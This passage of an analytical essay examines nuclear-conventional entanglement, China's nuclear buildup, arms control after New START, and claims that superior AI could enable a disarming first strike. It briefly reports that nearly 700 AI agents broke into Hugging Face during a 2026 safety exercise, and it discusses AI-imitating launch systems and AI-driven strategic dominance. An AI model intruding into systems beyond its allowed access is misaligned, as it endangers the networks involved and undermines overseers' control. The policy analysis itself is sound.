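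Finally, they argue that entanglement may make nuclear war less likely. Dual-capable missiles give an attacker more targets to destroy, a country whose forces are being worn down might seek peace, and an opponent might avoid attacking dual-use systems for fear of escalation. Ukraine's attacks are evidence against the third argument, because Ukraine struck both Russia's nuclear forces and its command systems after Russia had warned that such attacks could bring a nuclear response.

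### Why China mixes its nuclear and conventional missiles

Many American analysts assume that China combines its nuclear and conventional forces to deter the United States from attacking either. David Logan, whose testimony is quoted above, tested this idea in a study of China's land-based missiles. His summary, The China Story's *China's Missile Forces*, describes three ways nuclear and conventional missiles could overlap, which are operating in the same places, answering to the same commanders, and looking the same to an opponent.

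He found moderate entanglement. Mobile missiles can deploy far from their garrisons and end up near units of another kind, and the nuclear and conventional versions of some missiles may be impossible to tell apart. However, open sources suggest that China has separate chains of command for nuclear and conventional missiles, which conflicts with the claim in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability* that they share command networks. Both could be partly right, since separate chains of command might still use some of the same cables or buildings. Chinese military writers also look forward to closer integration of nuclear and conventional strikes.

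Logan found little evidence that China deliberately planned to deter the United States in this way. Chinese military writers mostly praise the practical benefits, such as the money saved by a missile that can do two jobs and the flexibility it gives commanders. This matches Zhao and Li's account of how the arrangement began. Logan relies on published sources, which might not reveal a secret strategy, but a strategy meant to deter the United States would work poorly if kept secret.

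He also found that Chinese analysts pay limited attention to the risks. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* finds Chinese strategists increasingly convinced that American non-nuclear weapons threaten China's nuclear forces. These findings are compatible, because a strategist can worry a great deal about a deliberate American attack while giving little thought to an accidental one. Such a strategist would tend to assume the worst in a war, as Acton warned.

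Americans could make the opposite mistake. If they believe China entangled its forces on purpose, they may assume its leaders have thought carefully about the consequences and will stay calm when American missiles hit a dual-capable brigade. Logan warns that this assumption could encourage the United States to take greater risks with an opponent that has not prepared for them.

### How much the quiet outcomes prove

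Kroenig and Massa support their case with history. Soviet fighters shot down American nuclear-capable bombers on reconnaissance flights in the early Cold War, and India used Mirage aircraft, which can carry nuclear weapons, against Pakistani forces in 1999. In 1991 the United States destroyed much of Iraq's command system with conventional weapons, and Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons. They concede that Iraq is an imperfect comparison because it had no nuclear weapons. Most of the other examples show that a country can use dual-capable aircraft in a fight without its opponent assuming that a nuclear attack has begun, but they offer little evidence about how a country would react to losing its own nuclear forces, which is the concern of the entanglement argument.

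The recent cases are better evidence on that point, at least for small losses. Entanglement theory predicts that states will attack nuclear-related targets for conventional reasons, and that the owners will suspect a larger plan and respond with threats or alerts more often than with nuclear weapons. Ukraine's attacks on Armavir and the bombers fit the first prediction well. After the radar strikes, some Russian officials blamed Washington, and one made a vague threat. But after Spider's Web, which did more visible damage, Russia responded conventionally. No sharp nuclear crisis followed these attacks.

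The cases cannot show whether the risk is low or negligible. Suppose the chance that an attack causes nuclear use is 2 per cent under one theory and 0.1 per cent under another, and an observer initially considers the theories equally likely. After four attacks without nuclear use, the observer should still give the first theory a 48 per cent chance of being right. If the risk under the first theory were 30 per cent per attack, that chance would fall to about 19 per cent. Four attacks without nuclear use are therefore fairly good evidence against an alarming version of the argument, but almost no evidence against Talmadge's view that the risk is low but higher than most officials believe.

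The attacks also lacked most of the conditions that are supposed to make entanglement dangerous. Ukraine and Iran have no nuclear weapons, so neither could follow up with a nuclear strike. Russia could retaliate as easily after losing seven heavy bombers as before. Spider's Web had taken a year and a half to prepare, so Moscow had some reason to think a similar attack would not follow soon. In a war over Taiwan, by contrast, China might lose launchers every day to a country that could follow up with nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that no large war between nuclear powers has tested the theory, and that no dual-use weapon has yet been in a position to disarm anyone.

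The most serious nuclear scare of the war in Ukraine came in autumn 2022, when Ukraine was winning back territory around Kharkiv and Kherson but had not attacked Russia's nuclear forces. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) recalls that William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke of a "genuine risk" that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons that autumn. The episode resembles the CSIS war games, in which the main danger came from leaders facing defeat. It suggests that losing a conventional war can frighten a government more than losing a few nuclear-capable aircraft, though in a large war a government could face both at once.

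Military planners may also generalize too much from Ukraine's success. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that countries are now calling the bluff of nuclear powers by attacking them with conventional weapons. If commanders conclude that bombers and early-warning radars are safe to hit, they will be less careful to avoid them in a war where the losses are much larger and the attacker also has nuclear weapons.

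## How do states respond to the fear of losing their nuclear forces, and what could reduce the danger?

Governments often have to act without the kind of evidence Russia had after Ukraine's drone attack in June 2025, when it could see which bombers it had lost and how. Silos and submarines take years to build, so a government that waits for proof that its nuclear force is vulnerable may run out of time to protect it. Just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, a planner who sees only a 10 per cent chance that a rival can find most of the country's mobile launchers may still want to buy more of them.

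AI makes it harder for states to tell whether a rival can find their nuclear forces. Winter-Levy pointed out on 80,000 Hours that other countries would notice if the United States filled the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if it used AI to get more out of data it already collects. Cautious Chinese planners may therefore assume that the software already works. If China builds more silos and warheads in response, American planners will prepare to attack them, even if the assumption was wrong.

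### Protecting the force, and what it costs

Winter-Levy also warned that some of the measures that protect a nuclear force make accidents more likely. The table compares the main ones.

| Response | How it protects the force | Main cost | Effect on accidents and hasty launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads | More survive the same attack | Money, and rivals build more too | Little direct effect |
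| Dispersal | The attacker must search a wider area | Weapons leave guarded bases, and the move can look like preparation to attack | Accidents more likely; may provoke an early attack |
| Decoys | The attacker wastes time and weapons | Money, crews, and harder counting for arms control | Little effect |
| Faster movement | The search area grows more quickly | Wear on vehicles and crews | Road accidents more likely |
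| Fewer radio signals | The attacker has less to intercept | Commanders know less about their own forces | Mistakes harder to notice and correct |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before warheads arrive | Leaders have only minutes to decide | Hasty launch much more likely |
| Delegated launch authority | Retaliation is possible without the capital | Weaker political control | Unauthorised or mistaken launch more likely |

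A larger arsenal is expensive and may bring little benefit. Acton and Panda expect the United States to start by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, Russia to match it, and China to keep building. The Congressional Budget Office projects that American nuclear modernisation will cost $946 billion through 2034 for a force about the same size as today's.

The United States also makes very few plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Its goal is 80 a year, but Los Alamos National Laboratory has recently made fewer than ten a year. Targeting 100 new Chinese silos takes 200 warheads. Once the nearly 2,000 warheads in storage ran out, making 200 more would take two and a half years at the target rate and more than 20 years at the recent rate.

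A larger arsenal might make entanglement less dangerous. If a conventional campaign happened to destroy 20 warheads, a country with 200 would lose 10% of its arsenal, while a country with 1,000 would lose 2% and have less reason to panic.

Launch on warning becomes riskier during a war, even if the sensors work as well as before. A warning system might never miss an attack but give a false alarm on 1 per cent of days. In peacetime, officials might put the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day at 1 in 100,000, so they would give an alarm about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. After a week of losing radars and launchers to conventional missiles, they might put the daily chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 50. The same alarm would then seem about 67 per cent likely to be real, giving them a much stronger reason to launch even though their fear could be groundless.

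The superpowers prepared differently for the loss of their leaders. Austin Long writes in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the United States has at various times delegated authority to lower commanders and relied on a clear line of succession. The Soviet Union had no clear succession, and its civilian leaders and military officers did not trust each other. It instead built Perimetr, a semi-automated system that would enable a launch without further orders if certain conditions were met. Long suggests that a leader with the same problem today might be tempted by an AI model that imitates the leader's own nuclear decisions, an option Long considers extremely risky.

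Decoys, spare communications links and quieter submarines are safer responses because they let leaders wait. A government that is sure enough that its nuclear forces will survive doesn't have to decide whether to launch before incoming missiles land.

### China as a test case

China's arsenal stayed at about 200 warheads for decades. *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) shows that the Pentagon's estimate rose from the low 200s in 2020 to 500 in 2023, and it reached the low 600s in 2024. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Три в уме* gives SIPRI's figure as 620. Growth may have slowed, although the Pentagon and SIPRI make separate estimates. China would have to add about 95 warheads a year to reach the 1,000 that the Pentagon expects by 2030.

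China has dug hundreds of missile silos. *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?* (Zhao, 2021) discusses the satellite evidence for new ones in Gansu and Xinjiang. China used to keep its forces at low alert, but Zhao's later work describes a shift towards rapid response and possibly launch on warning, which Chinese writers call early-warning counterstrike. The shift looks incomplete, because Acton and Panda report that few warheads are on China's long-range missiles from day to day, and missiles without warheads can't be used for launch on warning.

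Fear of American weapons could explain much of this. If an American attack destroyed 90 per cent of a 200-warhead arsenal and missile defences stopped ten of the remaining warheads, ten would get through. If the arsenal had 1,000 warheads, 90 would get through under the same assumptions.

But China's choices counter some American threats better than others. Silos make sense as a response to surveillance, since being able to find mobile launchers doesn't help an attacker destroy missiles whose positions were never secret, and extra warheads help against missile defence. Silos and launch on warning are poor protection against conventional cruise missiles. Snyder estimates that these missiles can destroy a silo, and early-warning satellites may not detect them at all because they are designed to detect the heat of a rocket launch. China therefore seems to be preparing mainly for a nuclear attack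 by ballistic missiles.

Chinese experts increasingly fear American non-nuclear weapons and the THAAD radar in South Korea, and this is better evidence of a link with conventional weapons and surveillance. But these experts do not set policy, and Beijing has not published its reasons.

American technology alone does not explain the timing of China's nuclear buildup. The United States used precision weapons on a large scale in 1991 and left the treaty that limited missile defences in 2002, yet China's arsenal barely grew until about 2020. AI is even less likely to be the original cause, because China must have planned the silos years before satellites photographed them in 2021.

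Experts disagree about whether China is moving toward aggression or just responding to better American nuclear capabilities, as Zhao (2024) explains in *The Real Reason Behind China's Nuclear Expansion*. If aggression is the motive, China might want a large arsenal to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Acton and Panda report that China is also developing more sophisticated regional nuclear weapons. These weapons fit the aggression explanation better than a fear that China's nuclear forces wouldn't survive an attack, because they add little to its ability to retaliate against American cities.

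*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) examines another, political explanation for the build-up. Leaders may believe that a bigger arsenal will make Washington take China more seriously, without having worked out how the weapons would be used or protected. Acton and Panda say that Beijing does not emphasise its build-up, which is odd for a country seeking prestige, although it did parade new nuclear missiles in September 2025. China's modern industrial base can also build silos quickly, so the same fears or ambitions produce more weapons than they would have 30 years ago.

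These explanations could all be partly true. There is good evidence that Chinese experts fear for their country's deterrent, but little evidence that conventional weapons or AI caused the build-up.

### Remedies and their price

Governments could separate nuclear forces from conventional ones, the remedy that Carnegie's work on entanglement most directly suggests. Separation would make their forces less flexible. If China reserved 100 of its 300 DF-26 launchers for nuclear weapons, for example, it would have a third fewer for conventional strikes on ships and air bases. Outsiders could use satellites to check whether nuclear and conventional missiles used different bases and vehicles, but they could not check whether the units shared cables or software. The United States plans to replace satellites that carry both nuclear and tactical messages with a separate system for each.

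A state can limit its own targeting without an agreement. Posen wanted NATO to keep its attack submarines out of the Barents Sea, and a president could similarly forbid strikes on early-warning radars or on missile brigades that handle nuclear warheads. In the Taiwan example, sparing every DF-26 launcher with a nuclear role would leave about 100 launchers that could still fire conventional missiles at American ships. China would also have a reason to move more conventional missiles into the protected brigades. Beijing could not verify a promise of restraint before a war, and during one it could only observe which targets the Americans had not struck.

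Acton and Panda describe a broader kind of restraint, in which the United States would keep the ability to attack the nuclear forces of one great power, probably Russia, and plan less ambitiously against the other. They say official reviews since the Cold War have not seriously considered such alternatives. This approach would reduce the number of warheads the United States needs, but it might not reassure Beijing much, because the conventional missiles and surveillance satellites would remain.

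Acton has also proposed keep-out zones around satellites in high orbits, where many early-warning satellites operate. Each country would promise not to bring its spacecraft within a set distance of another's. If the zone extended 500 kilometres and an intruder approached at 100 metres per second, the satellite's owner would have about 83 minutes to respond. Countries would give up little military capability, mainly the ability to inspect each other's satellites up close, and telescopes and radars on the ground could detect violations. But the zones would not stop a missile launched from the ground, a laser or a cyberattack, and a country that had decided to destroy the satellites would ignore them.

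Limits on surveillance have few supporters. Armies need satellites to find conventional missiles, and nobody could verify a limit on the software that analyses the images. Surveillance also makes arms control possible. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used to check compliance. A narrower limit might work better, such as an agreement between navies not to follow missile submarines in certain waters, though this would hamper the hunt for attack submarines there. The country that owns the missile submarines would also struggle to verify compliance, because quiet pursuers are hard to detect.

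The Federation of American Scientists includes confidence-building measures among its policy options, and advance notice of missile launches is a familiar example. Russia and the United States agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. They could extend the agreement to boost-glide weapons and large dispersal exercises with little difficulty, and each could check whether the other's actions matched its notices. Notification would help least in a war, since no commander would announce a strike in advance.

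Once a war has begun, a crisis channel would let Washington explain that it had hit a nuclear launcher by mistake. The federation's paper mentions CATALINK, a proposed communications system for leaders that is meant to keep working in a crisis. Such channels would not make conventional forces less effective, but a government planning a disarming attack would send the same reassuring message. An explanation would be more believable if the United States also took a step China could see, such as pausing its strikes on missile bases.

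Reviews of weaknesses in NC3 are probably the easiest remedy, because a government can conduct them alone and without giving up any conventional forces. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has urged all nuclear-armed states to conduct them, and Congress ordered an American review in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using AI to find cyber vulnerabilities, which it considers one of the lower-risk applications. Opponents cannot verify the results, but they don't need to, because the aim is to give the government good reason to trust its own deterrent. A review that found serious flaws would increase the government's fear until engineers fixed them.

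### Why pledges of human control do not help

The pledge that presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in November 2024 covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent describes an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

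Neither pledge would have helped in the Taiwan example, where people already made the important decisions and the danger came from what they believed about one another. To help there, a pledge would have to cover how AI finds targets or which targets commanders may attack.

The pledges do discourage leaders from one dangerous response to fear, which is handing the launch decision to an AI version of Perimetr. Long calls agreements on human control the "lowest-hanging fruit" and says future efforts will have to deal with verification and transparency. That will be difficult because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret.

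### Arms control after New START

New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), it had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed launchers, and provided for inspections and data exchanges. Each country deploys about 1,800 warheads, more than the limit, largely because the treaty counted each bomber as carrying only one. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the Trump administration later called the treaty obsolete because it did not include China.

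Acton and Panda wrote in July 2026 that neither the United States nor Russia was known to have exceeded the limits of the expired New START treaty, but they doubted that this would last, partly because each country now knows less about the other's forces. They recall a joke that some of the treaty's biggest fans were the American officers who planned nuclear strikes, because it gave them a limited and regularly inspected set of targets. A similar treaty would do less to reduce entanglement, because New START did not limit conventional cruise missiles such as the Tomahawk.

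On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" but contains no limits, inspections or timetable. Trump spoke of cutting the number of nuclear weapons, but analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) did not expect major agreements.

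The next day Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said there was no reason to expect negotiations soon. RTVE reports that he also wanted any security agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. That would bring conventional weapons and surveillance into the talks, but it would make an agreement much harder to reach. Kommersant reports that Russia wants to count the British and French arsenals, an idea both countries reject, and that China has shown no interest in joining arms control talks. London, Paris and Beijing object that their arsenals are much smaller than those of Russia and the United States.

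### The US-China dialogue on AI

China and the United States also have a separate dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they agreed to it in September 2026 and that the White House said it would meet by November. In a speech quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that they planned to continue the talks in Shenzhen, where Bessent later said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

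In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

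This channel could help if a company's AI agent broke into a nuclear network by accident. Unplanned intrusion is a real risk. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The channel would be less useful if the agent belonged to the military, because the government responsible would have to admit to a secret operation.

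The topics announced so far do not include conventional attacks on dual-capable missiles, the tracking of missile submarines or attacks on early-warning satellites. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. Zhao's report on the politics of China's build-up says that Chinese officials want to stabilise relations with the United States before they discuss nuclear issues. For now, reviews of NC3 and restraint in targeting are more practical than a new agreement, because either government could begin them alone.

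## How does this differ from the claim that superintelligence could disarm a rival outright?

In the Taiwan example, nobody set out to destroy China's nuclear forces. Some writers on AI go further and claim that a country with a large enough lead in AI could disarm a nuclear rival on purpose. Strategists call this a splendid first strike, an attack that destroys or disables an opponent's whole nuclear force so that no significant retaliation follows. Most versions of the claim involve superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

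### Who makes the claim, and on what conditions

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most confident version of this claim in 2024. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares superintelligence to a workforce of billions of automated scientists and engineers that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He writes that better sensors would locate even the quietest submarines, and that millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border and sabotage the rival's nuclear weapons. Robot factories could then build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, or of months if AI progress became very rapid. He accepts that unknown scientific limits and practical obstacles might slow this down, but does not expect them to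 change the outcome.

His historical examples support less than he claims. In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition had a technological lead over Iraq of 20 to 30 years, and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But the coalition largely failed to destroy Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and hunting them was the part of the war most like a disarming strike. For missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped 99 per cent of about 300 weapons, but if those weapons had been nuclear, about three warheads would still have got through.

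*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, is more cautious. It distinguishes two levels of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well. It might do so by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, by building missile defences that stopped all retaliation, or by generating deceptions so elaborate that the rival no longer knew what was happening. The paper presents each of these as a possibility, not a forecast.

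They also doubt that a rival would do nothing. Their central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which any state that bids for dominance can expect others to sabotage its AI project with cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. They believe this already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

Pimpale's argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) does not rely on superintelligence. He lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware costly,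 and the country with the better AI could afford several huge projects at once. Pimpale's longer essay assumes AI that can do most office work and programming, and considers only the United States and China capable of attempting such a strike.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that if only one country's military controlled very powerful AI, it would outsmart others at every turn, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. The essay also describes swarms of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army. Disarming a nuclear power is harder than defeating an army, though, because a country can fire missiles from silos and submarines without winning a battle.

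OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, bringing a century of progress by 2040. The US Navy is planning 12 new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last of them first went on patrol, detection science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper does not predict this. It draws on interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom felt able to say confidently what AI would do.

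### The two accounts side by side

| | Entanglement | Deliberate disarming |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Win a conventional war | Remove the rival's nuclear force |
| Timing | During a war, when nuclear forces are probably dispersed | Easiest in peacetime, when most are at known bases |
| Speed | Losses over days or weeks | Minutes or hours, after months or years of preparation |
| Completeness | A few launchers, one submarine or a radar may be enough | Every weapon, or all but the few that missile defences can stop |
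| AI required | Somewhat better surveillance, or a rival's belief in it | Superintelligence for Aschenbrenner; automated engineering for Pimpale |
| What counts as success | Victory in the conventional war, which nuclear escalation would spoil | No significant retaliation, or surrender without a fight |

A single missile submarine that stays hidden would defeat a disarming strike. It would do much less to prevent inadvertent escalation, because its government may be losing launchers and radars every day and may not know whether the submarine is safe. Stefanick's forecast that submarines will stay hidden for 20 years is therefore strong evidence against the disarming claim but much weaker evidence against the risk from entanglement.

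### The arithmetic of survivors

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average, five launchers survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The table shows how high the chance of destroying each launcher must be before the attack is likely to destroy them all.

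| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

The attacker also has to destroy the rest of the rival's nuclear forces. Firing two modern warheads at each silo gives about a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200 silos in the earlier example. Combined with the 37 per cent chance of destroying all the launchers, the chance of destroying both is about 5 per cent, and the attacker would still have to find and destroy the submarines. Pimpale points out that Britain and France have promised to treat an attack on the United States as an attack on themselves, so China would have to think about their submarines as well.

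In reality, the outcomes would be correlated, because one countermeasure that the attacker had failed to discover could save many launchers at once. For example, an attack might be 99.9 per cent reliable against each of 100 launchers, but with a 10 per cent chance that the defender has secretly moved 30 of them into tunnels and left decoys in their place. The attacker would still have about an 81 per cent chance of destroying all 100, but in one case out of ten at least 30 launchers would survive, enough to destroy dozens of cities.

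Shared causes can also favour the attacker. If the only uncertainty is whether a new tracking system works, and it finds either every launcher or very few, then a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher is also a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all. The arithmetic alone therefore can't rule out a fully disarming first strike. But a president considering one would have to know why the system might fail, and the attacker can't test it against a rival's best countermeasures.

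Inadvertent escalation requires far less accuracy than this. A conventional campaign with only a 5 per cent chance of hitting each of the same 100 launchers would leave about 95 intact, but it would have a 99.4 per cent chance of hitting at least one.

### Fast takeoff and windows of vulnerability

Aschenbrenner's shortest timetable depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within weeks or months. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said the danger depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. If a new tracking method takes six months to put into service and the rival takes 18 months to notice it and change how its crews behave, the rival is exposed for a year. The rival has time to adapt if the method is instead built openly over three years. Winter-Levy calls these periods of exposure windows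 of vulnerability. They can open even without a fast takeoff if a government responds slowly.

He and Lalwani expect several obstacles to outlast even a sudden leap in AI:

- The laws of physics still apply, so seawater will go on absorbing radar waves.
- Armed forces take much longer to adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it, because they have to test it, revise their plans and retrain people.
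- The attack would involve thousands of steps with no room for error, and preparing for it could provoke the rival into striking first.
- Nobody can try out the plan on the rival's real submarines or command networks.
- Leaders would have to believe what the AI told them, and they would worry about legitimacy and public support.

History supports the last of these. For several years after 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack and did not want to be seen as the aggressor in another war. He adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but nobody knows how bad it would be to live in a world where a rival had won the AI race. A leader might well prefer to let a rival win that race than to risk nuclear war.

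Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point about armed forces to Pruet and colleagues, comparing a military with access to powerful AI to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Slow institutions can hurt the defender too. Amodei observed in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to pass a law, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. A defence ministry that takes as long to approve new launcher shelters would give an attacker time to catch up.

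### Geist on deception and computation

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Lalwani and Winter-Levy both cite on 80,000 Hours, offers two reasons why even extremely capable AI might not find everything. One is deception. A defender can also use AI to work out which decoys, movements and false signals would mislead the attacker most, and this could cancel out much of what the attacker gains from better surveillance.

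Intelligence alone does not defeat deception. Suppose a crew parks its launcher in one of ten identical sheds. If the attacker's sensors receive the same signals from every shed, even the best possible AI will pick the right one only a tenth of the time. The attacker could fire at all ten, but doing so for 100 launchers hidden this way would take at least 1,000 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. It might do better to look for a difference the defender has overlooked, such as warmth from an engine, and a superintelligent system would probably be good at that.

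Geist also argues that some of the problems involved may be computationally intractable, meaning that the work needed to solve them grows so quickly with their size that no practical computer could finish. Coordinating an attack can be such a problem. Finding the best order for just 20 steps means choosing among more than two billion billion sequences, and each extra step multiplies that number. Computers often find a good answer to such problems without finding the best one, so intractability does not make an attack impossible. A good plan is usually enough in war, but a splendid first strike needs one that is close to perfect. Winter-Levy says he is not sure he would go as far as Geist.

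*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) raises a simpler doubt about Aschenbrenner's claim. The first nuclear weapons contained no computers, and today's warheads are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders may be easier to attack, and Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten them. He thinks it might mainly delay retaliation while other weapons carried out the rest of the attack.

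### How an attacker might get around these obstacles

Pimpale suggests that an attacker could reduce the chance of any launchers surviving by striking without warning in peacetime, when mobile launchers are in their garrisons, bombers are parked and most submarines are in port. If the attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, the chance that no launcher survives is 37 per cent when 100 launchers are dispersed, but about 90 per cent when they sit in ten garrisons. The attacker would still need to find the few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the rival could launch.

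He also relies on missile defence to stop weapons that survive. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and he puts the success rate of each at 55 per cent. If five missiles survive, each carrying one warhead, firing eight interceptors at each gives about a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. If each missile carries three warheads, the 44 interceptors have only about a 21 per cent chance of stopping all 15. If each warhead also travels with nine convincing decoys, there are 150 objects to shoot at, and most will have no interceptor aimed at them.

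With 3,000 interceptors, the defence could fire 20 at every one of those objects and would almost certainly stop the warheads, unless the interceptors shared a flaw. Pimpale imagines an even larger defence, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. His case depends on whether any country could afford it. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. If AI made that system ten times cheaper, it would cost about $17.5 billion a year, which the United States could easily afford, but it still wouldn't stop Russia's missiles.

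In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000, making defence cheaper than attack. That is a hundredfold reduction, but the same article forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold cut would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, so defence would still cost more than attack if it needed several interceptors per warhead.

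Even a tenfold cut in rocket costs would be hard to reach. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To make rockets ten times cheaper, the cost of building and launching them would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of the price of components also pays for intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He does not count on better robots, which could reduce costs further.

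An attacker with better AI might also answer each new defence faster than its rival could invent the next. Pimpale expects this, and estimates that a country could prepare a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If AI cut the cost of weapons tenfold over five years at a steady rate, a country seven months behind would pay only about 30 per cent more than the leader at any given moment, so the lead would have to grow a great deal. Pimpale thinks it might, because better AI speeds up the development of the next AI and governments may stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies.

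His two main answers are also hard to combine, because a surprise attack requires secrecy and a shield of 100,000 interceptors would be very hard to hide. Long before it was finished, the rival would send launchers out of their garrisons and keep more submarines at sea. Pimpale suggests disguise, such as hiding nuclear weapons inside what looks like a constellation of orbiting data centres. That would break the Outer Space Treaty, and a single spy could expose it.

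### Winning without firing

The attacker could instead build its forces openly and let the rival conclude that resistance was hopeless. Pimpale sees this as a way to avoid any loss of life, since a government that knew it would be disarmed might give in without a fight. The government would only need to believe that a strike was likely enough to work, not that it was certain to.

Winter-Levy is sceptical that nuclear-armed states give in so easily. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they cannot make North Korea do much against its will. North Korea has a nuclear deterrent, so this example is better evidence about states whose weapons survive than about disarmed ones. For disarmed or non-nuclear opponents, he cites Vietnam and the Taliban, which both outlasted an American military with far better technology.

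A threatened government would also have desperate options. Goldstein and Salib suggest that it might give more officers the authority to launch, or install a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly tells it not to. It might even threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would reach the attacker regardless of its missile defences. That threat may not be credible, because the smoke in most nuclear-winter studies comes from burning cities, not from explosions in remote places. The other two options are more credible, despite the risk of accidents.

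### How fast AI research is moving

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he calls on the industry to slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that he believes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, is "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet without human involvement. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman agreed that companies need to control the pace.

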